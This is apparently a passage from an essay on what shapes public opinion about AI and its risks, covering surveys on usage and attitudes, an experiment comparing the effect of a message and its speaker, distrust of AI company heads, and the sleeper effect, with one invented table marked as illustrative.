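Using AI is a more direct experience, and regular users tend to like it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. Among all Americans, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one. Using the tools may have reassured people, or people who already liked AI may have been more willing to use it.

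MarketingProfs reports that in a late 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it could end the human race, compared with 36% overall. As with Scott Alexander's readers, they may have been worried before they learned about AI, and some may have overestimated what they knew.

Trends over time give little support to the idea that experience reassures people. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, but Americans' opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that use had increased while views had worsened. These trends don't contradict the finding about weekly users, who could like AI as much as ever while everyone else becomes more hostile to it.

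Using AI in ordinary ways may not teach people much about AI risk. Someone whose chatbot invents a restaurant learns that AI makes mistakes, and may find it harder to imagine such a system taking over.

### Does it matter who delivers the message?

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the message and the speaker separately. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or to a control group that read none. Two texts said AI saves energy and helps monitor the environment, and two said it uses as much electricity as some countries. For each message, one version came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet.

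Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5.

| Message | From a scientist | From the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Compared with the control group, changing the message moved opinion by about 50 points, while changing the speaker moved it by two at most. The speaker had a detectable effect on only one of the many outcomes, whether people would prefer a fridge with AI in it. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

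Brodeur and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Hafner and others on how people choose to heat their homes. It compared four kinds of messenger who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, and again only the content of the message mattered, not who delivered it.

This is evidence against the strong version of the fourth view, but the two speakers in the AI experiment were rather alike. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. A scientist and an oil company might have produced a larger difference. Claims about superintelligence are also harder to check than claims about a data centre's electricity use, so people have to rely more on the speaker's judgement.

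In the experiment, participants who read about AI's energy use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, and somewhat more willing to regulate AI companies. The texts about AI's benefits didn't make people clearly more optimistic about its effect on humanity. Concern about one harm can therefore spread to a broader opinion of AI, which is encouraging for people who want to begin with familiar harms, though thinking worse of AI is far from believing that it might cause extinction.

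### Company heads as messengers

The speakers who attracted most attention in September 2026 were the heads of AI companies, and most Americans don't trust them. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 45% said they didn't trust these leaders at all, another 29% said "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot. Yet 55% of people in the Reuters poll thought slowing AI development would be good, as several of these leaders had just said, and 13% thought it would be bad.

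People may have agreed with the proposal for their own reasons, regardless of who made it. The distrust may even have increased their support. Someone who thinks executives are reckless will readily believe that they are building something dangerous, while someone who thinks they exaggerate to attract investors will discount their warnings. A poll that measures only trust puts both people in the same group.

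An experiment could separate them by giving participants the same warning from a scientist, a company head or a campaigner and asking why they believed or doubted it. Existing results don't show which speaker would be most persuasive. The expert opinion argument did poorly in the AI Impacts polls, perhaps because it quoted a low number. In the climate experiments, both scientists and activists lost some trust when they asked people to change their own behaviour. What speakers say or ask for may affect their credibility as much as their job does.

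### When people forget who said it

A speaker's influence may also change with time. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reason for doubting it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings about fake news, explains that people first connect the message with a reason to reject it, such as a label calling it false, but later remember the message without connecting it with the label.

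Suppose two groups hear the same warning about AI, one from a scientist they trust and the other from an executive they don't, and then rate their concern out of ten.

| Invented example | Straight afterwards | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted scientist | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Distrusted executive | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| No message | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The executive's warning has gained 0.3 points, which is a sleeper effect. If it had stayed at 5.1 while the scientist's fell to 5.3, the gap would also have narrowed, but only because the scientist's message had faded. To show a sleeper effect, a study therefore has to measure the distrusted message's effect twice and find that it rose.

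In a 2004 meta-analysis of this effect, Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time mainly when the arguments were strong and the reason for doubt made a strong impression at first. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after hearing it. Someone who knows from the start that an AI executive is speaking may not listen closely enough to remember the argument later.

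The effect of a source can fade quickly in a laboratory. *The continued influence effect and situation models* tested participants after a 45-minute delay, in the expectation that the immediate influence of a source's credibility would have disappeared by then. Outside the laboratory, people may hear the same executive repeat the same warning every week, which would keep reminding them who said it.

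Because of the sleeper effect, an audience may remember an argument longer than they remember who made it, so campaigners have a reason to care about the quality of an argument even when a famous person delivers it. The effect would also help a company. A listener might dismiss an executive's assurance that AI is safe because he sells AI, but a few months later she may remember only that somebody explained why it was safe.
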